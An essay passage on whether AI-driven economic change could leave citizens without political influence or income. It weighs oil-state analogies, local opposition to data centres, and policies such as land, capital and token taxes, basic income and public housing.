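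Economic and political power could also reinforce each other. An AI firm might spend part of its profits on lobbying and win a lower tax rate, which would raise its profits and let it lobby harder the next year. Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing the firm to pay everyone an income would shift the danger to the state. Citizens who used to fund the state would depend on it for their living, so it would have economic power over them.

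Elections could continue, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to matter less as officials rely on AI to draft and apply laws. Protest might also become less effective, because AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could let a government stop unrest without the help of police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse to act against a crowd.

The treatment of pensioners is evidence against this argument. Most do no paid work and none will be called up to fight, yet in rich countries they receive a large share of public spending, and politicians are afraid to cut it. Younger voters support pensions partly because they expect to need them, so the comparison with people who lose work to AI isn't exact. Still, it suggests that people can keep receiving support from a state that no longer needs their work, as long as elections still decide who governs.

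### The comparison with oil

Oil states, which political scientists call rentier states, are the closest existing example of governments funded by something other than their citizens' work. In Equatorial Guinea, oil had raised output per person to near the level of some European countries by the mid-2000s, but a 2006 survey put about three quarters of the population below the national poverty line. Kuwait's government, also funded by oil, gives citizens subsidised food, free health care and help with housing. These benefits continued after the emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024. Foreign workers, who make up most of the population, get far less.

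People can therefore lose political influence and still have enough to eat, if their government chooses to provide for them. Kuwaiti citizens, however, have no reliable way to make their government keep doing so.

Norway is the usual counter-example. It was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969. It taxes their oil profits at 78 per cent and puts its oil revenue into a fund worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. A budget rule limits what governments normally spend from it to about 3 per cent of its value a year. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a large windfall well. But most Norwegian adults have jobs outside the oil industry, and the state still needs their work and taxes, so we can't infer from Norway what would happen if citizens' work were worth almost nothing.

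Research on the resource curse is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from before they had oil, and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took oil production away from foreign companies and started keeping most of the profits.

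If Ross and Andersen are right, the danger from oil wealth comes when the government itself collects the money, so taxing AI as a solution could carry the same danger. However, the evidence that oil helps dictators stay in power is stronger than the evidence that it brings down established democracies. Still, Venezuela had been a democracy for about forty years before it slid into authoritarian rule.

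Even a democracy may not keep paying its citizens a fixed share of resource revenue. Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. When oil revenue fell, the governor cut the 2016 dividend by about half, to $1,022. The state's highest court ruled in 2017 that the dividend had to compete with other spending in the annual budget. Alaskans could absorb the cut because they had other income, but a family living only on the dividend would have lost about half its income.

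### Protest and conflict

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, so each loss of human influence leads to the next and hardly anyone resists. He expects people who lose work or status to organise, as English textile workers did when they smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. Countries would also take different paths, so people would be unlikely to lose influence everywhere at once. European welfare and employment laws, for example, might absorb shocks that would cause more hardship in the United States.

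People might also react before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a political break that begins when people expect extremely advanced AI and becomes strong enough to change how the AI develops. If many people believed that AI would disempower them, their reaction could help prevent it.

Jedlička somewhat understates what Kulveit and colleagues say about resistance. They consider whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both the law and public opinion. They also propose limits on what AI can own and decide, but expect these to be temporary. The more money a limit costs, the greater the incentive to get around it, and countries that adopt strict limits may fall behind those that don't. Their scenario therefore includes resistance but assumes it eventually fails,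 and Jedlička is right that they give little evidence for this assumption.

Protests against new machinery in nineteenth-century Britain had mixed results. The government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, textile workers who broke machines, and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s had more success. The courts transported hundreds of them to Australia, but many farmers put off buying new machines. Economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that areas close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Parliament passed the reform a year later, though it did not give labourers the vote.

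Jedlička acknowledges that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it. He also expects people whose jobs depend on AI to defend it. His paper gives reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but he does not estimate how often resistance would succeed.

### How communities have responded to data centres

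Loudoun County in Virginia is a small test of whether a government that relies on revenue from data centres still responds to residents. County officials say data centres generate a third of the budget on 3 per cent of the land, according to CBS News' *A Virginia county's economy depends on data centers*. The money has paid for new schools and well-kept roads.

Even so, in March 2025 Loudoun County's elected supervisors began requiring public hearings and a vote before developers can build data centres in certain zones, where they previously had the right to build without the supervisors' approval. The change came late. The county already has about 200 data centres, and CBS News reports that more than 100 others are on the way. The official who helped bring the industry to Loudoun admits that some of the sites are too close to homes.

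Neighbouring Fairfax County tightened its data centre rules in September 2024 but exempted a contested project a few hundred feet from townhouses. In the Associated Press article *As data centers proliferate, conflict with local communities follows* (2024), a county supervisor said she voted for the project because data centres were coming anyway and Fairfax should benefit. A resident who had fought it said he didn't know how anyone could take on the industry.

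Opposition has since spread. Most Americans don't want a data centre in their area, according to the Urban Institute, a research organisation (Balu, 2026, *Most Americans Do Not Want a Data Center in Their Area*). In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting new data centre applications for a year. That month, Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large project, but the developer then pursued a redesigned version outside the city limits. In November, Georgia voters replaced two members of the commission that regulates electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills.

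NCRC's *The Local Costs of the AI Boom* cites an estimate that opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of data centre projects between March and June 2025. The estimate counts short delays and cancellations equally. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building data centres for AI. The August 2026 pause on grid approvals in Texas affected a much larger area than a refusal by one town would, but pausing approvals does not disconnect data centres that are already running.

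These reactions support Jedlička's view that people would not simply watch. They came when the harm was still mostly noise, spoiled views and higher bills, and hunger would presumably provoke much stronger ones. But today's protesters still have wages, and officials still need their taxes and votes. A data centre is also easy to oppose, because a council can refuse one building and the developer will go elsewhere. Councils have no such power over the world price of grain, which could rise if solar farms replaced crops on another continent.

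Voters may also disagree about whether high land prices are a problem. Most American households own their home and become richer on paper when land prices rise. Prince William County's voters, for example, elected a supervisor who had promised to limit house building. A majority could keep data centres out of its own neighbourhoods and still do nothing for tenants who can't afford their rent.

### Taxes on land, machines and tokens

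A tax on land would help with the fourth condition, insufficient asset income, by giving people who own no land a share of the rent. The tax need not reduce output. Suppose a data centre would pay $10,000 a year for a plot and a farmer would pay $4,000. If the owner owes $5,000 a year in tax however the plot is used, renting to the data centre leaves $5,000 after tax and renting to the farmer loses $1,000, so the owner still chooses the data centre. The owner can't pass on the tax by charging more, because the data centre was already paying as much as the plot was worth to it.

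A tax on servers is different because investors can decide not to buy them. If they want a return of at least 5 per cent and a server earns 8 per cent, a tax that takes half of that leaves them with 4 per cent, so they don't buy the server.

However, a land tax leaves the farmer without a field, since the data centre can still offer more for it, so the tax has to be combined with some way of getting food and housing to people. The tax also falls on homeowners who have valuable land but little cash, although a government could let them delay payment until they sell. Officials would have to separate the value of each property's land from the value of its buildings.

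A land tax would not raise enough money today to replace wages. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 5 per cent of income goes to natural resources. Five per cent of American output is about $4,500 per person per year. The tax would raise more if land became very scarce, which is also when people would need the money most.

Once AI can do every job, Growiec and colleagues expect most income to go to the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital. They therefore favour taxing capital to fund a basic income, or giving everyone a share of the capital. Owners can move capital abroad, so a high tax would require international cooperation. The researchers' survey ranks policies by how much they reduce inequality. Its model leaves out land and energy, so it can't show whether people's income under these policies would pay for a home.

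Another proposal in the survey, from the AI Futures Project, would cap total computing power and the number of robots. Companies would bid for permits to build them, and the government would pay the proceeds to citizens. This would act on the first two conditions by limiting the number of machines competing for land and power. Society would lose everything the extra machines would have produced, and the cap would fail if a major country refused to join.

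A token tax would be a charge on the use of AI. AI companies bill customers by the token, a small piece of text that a language model processes or produces. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose adding a percentage to the bill and paying it to the country where the customer lives. If a customer in Argentina spent $100 on an AI service, a 10 per cent tax would give Argentina $10, even if the servers were in Texas. The tax would raise money for countries that use AI but have no large AI companies.

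A tax on AI tokens would be hard to enforce because only the AI company can see exactly how many tokens its model used. Irwin and colleagues want the firms that rent out computing power to check the count. If that failed, tax officials would charge a typical amount for the type of model, and as a last resort they would inspect how the model produced its answers. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods don't work reliably yet. Companies could avoid the tax by running AI on their own computers. The United States might also threaten tariffs, as it did when European countries taxed digital services.

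The tax would apply only to final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. In the AI scenario, an employer who replaced staff with AI would pay no tax, because the AI is a business expense, so the tax would do little to protect wages. Revenue would also shrink as people's share of spending on AI services fell. If people bought $90 of every $100 of AI services, a 10 per cent tax would raise $9, but if they bought only $1, it would raise 10 cents.

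Irwin and colleagues intend the tax for an earlier stage, when people are still the main consumers. Growiec and colleagues consider it the least effective policy in their survey because they expect AI software to become plentiful and earn a shrinking share of income.

### Why cash may not pay for a home

The simplest way to spend the money is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It would replace lost wages or asset income and let people choose what to buy. But if the price of necessities rises by 5 per cent a year, a fixed payment buys half as much after about 14 years. Growiec and colleagues suggest linking the payment to income from capital, though they warn that owners of capital would lobby for slower increases.

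Linking the payment to prices doesn't solve the problem if there are too few homes. Suppose a town has 100 flats and 110 families, and each family would pay up to $800 a month for a flat. Competition pushes the rent to about $800, and ten families have nowhere to live. The government then gives every family $300 a month. If they are all willing to spend it on housing, the rent rises to about $1,100, and ten families still have nowhere to live. Landlords receive nearly all the money given to the hundred families who have flats.

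Government cash payments can help people keep their homes when they are competing with AI for land. Suppose a town has enough flats, but a data centre developer would pay the equivalent of $1,000 a month for the land under each one. Families who can pay only $800 would lose their homes. If the government gave each family $300 a month, they could outbid the developer, who wouldn't receive the payment. But if the developer's offer rose to $2,000, the payment would have to rise to more than $1,200. The cost of protecting people this way therefore depends on how much AI earns from the land.

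*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with one good that AI makes cheaply and another in fixed supply. In the model, transferring money raises the price of the fixed good if the recipient would spend more of the money on that good than the payer would. For example, if a rich person would spend $10 of an extra $100 on housing and a tenant would spend $40, moving $100 from the rich person to the tenant adds $30 to the demand for housing.

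Cheap AI goods can have the same effect as cash in Song's theoretical model. If a family's bill for clothes and appliances falls from $500 to $200 a month, it has $300 more to bid for housing. If it buys more of them and still spends $500, it has nothing extra to bid. Song used AI tools extensively in the work and notes that the proofs still need a final check by hand.

Studies disagree about how much housing support raises rents. Gabrielle Fack found that in France in the 1990s, each extra euro of housing benefit raised rents by about 78 cents. Michael Eriksen and Amanda Ross found that an increase in American housing vouchers had no measurable effect on rents overall. The difference may depend on how easily landlords and builders can provide more homes. Trials of basic income can't settle the question because they usually pay too few people to affect a town's rents.

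### Setting aside food, homes and power

A government could provide necessities directly. India gives about 800 million people 5 kilos of free grain each per month. That is roughly 600 calories a day, enough to prevent the worst hunger but far from a full diet. If prices rise, recipients still get the same amount of grain, and the government pays more. But unless the government has a supply to draw on, its purchases push up the price for everyone else, as they did in wartime Bengal.

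Song finds that people are usually at least as satisfied with cash as with goods of the same value, since they can choose what to buy. But providing a good directly is the cheapest way to make sure that everyone gets a minimum amount of it.

About four fifths of Singapore's residents live in flats built by the state's housing board. Most of them buy their flats on 99-year leases, though buyers of second-hand flats still have to pay high market prices. The state owns most of the land and bought much of it under a law that let it pay less than the market price, so the original landowners bore part of the cost. Land set aside for public housing can't go to a data centre unless the government changes its use.

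Money from data centres could help pay for homes elsewhere. *Data Centers Are Reshaping Communities*, written by Su (2026) for the Urban Institute, argues that existing and approved data centres will probably keep bringing in revenue, and considers how local governments could use it to make housing more affordable. If a county spent $50 million a year on homes that each needed $200,000 of public money, it could add 250 homes a year. Building homes would do more to relieve a shortage than helping tenants pay higher rents. But a county that relied on data centres for its housing budget would have another reason to approve more of them.

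Zoning acts on the second condition by reserving land for homes or farms, however much others would pay for it. The cost is the income that a more profitable use would have brought. Amazon, for example, paid $700 million for the site in Bristow. Zoning becomes harder to keep in place as AI firms offer more for land. It can also make housing scarcer if it reserves land for a few large houses and bans flats.

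Governments can also reserve electricity for people. A 2025 Texas law requires very large new users, including data centres, to be able to cut their power use in a grid emergency, so that households are less likely to lose theirs. This helps for a few hours but doesn't stop data centres from pushing up electricity prices the rest of the year. A stronger policy would guarantee each household 500 kilowatt-hours a month at 10 cents each. If the market price rose to 30 cents, the guarantee would cost the government or the power companies $100 a month per household.

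Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Later governments could still repeal the tax or stop spending the money on people. Some kinds of support are easier to withdraw than others. Alaska's governor halved the state's yearly dividend to residents by vetoing part of a budget, whereas taking back public flats would mean evicting the people living in them.
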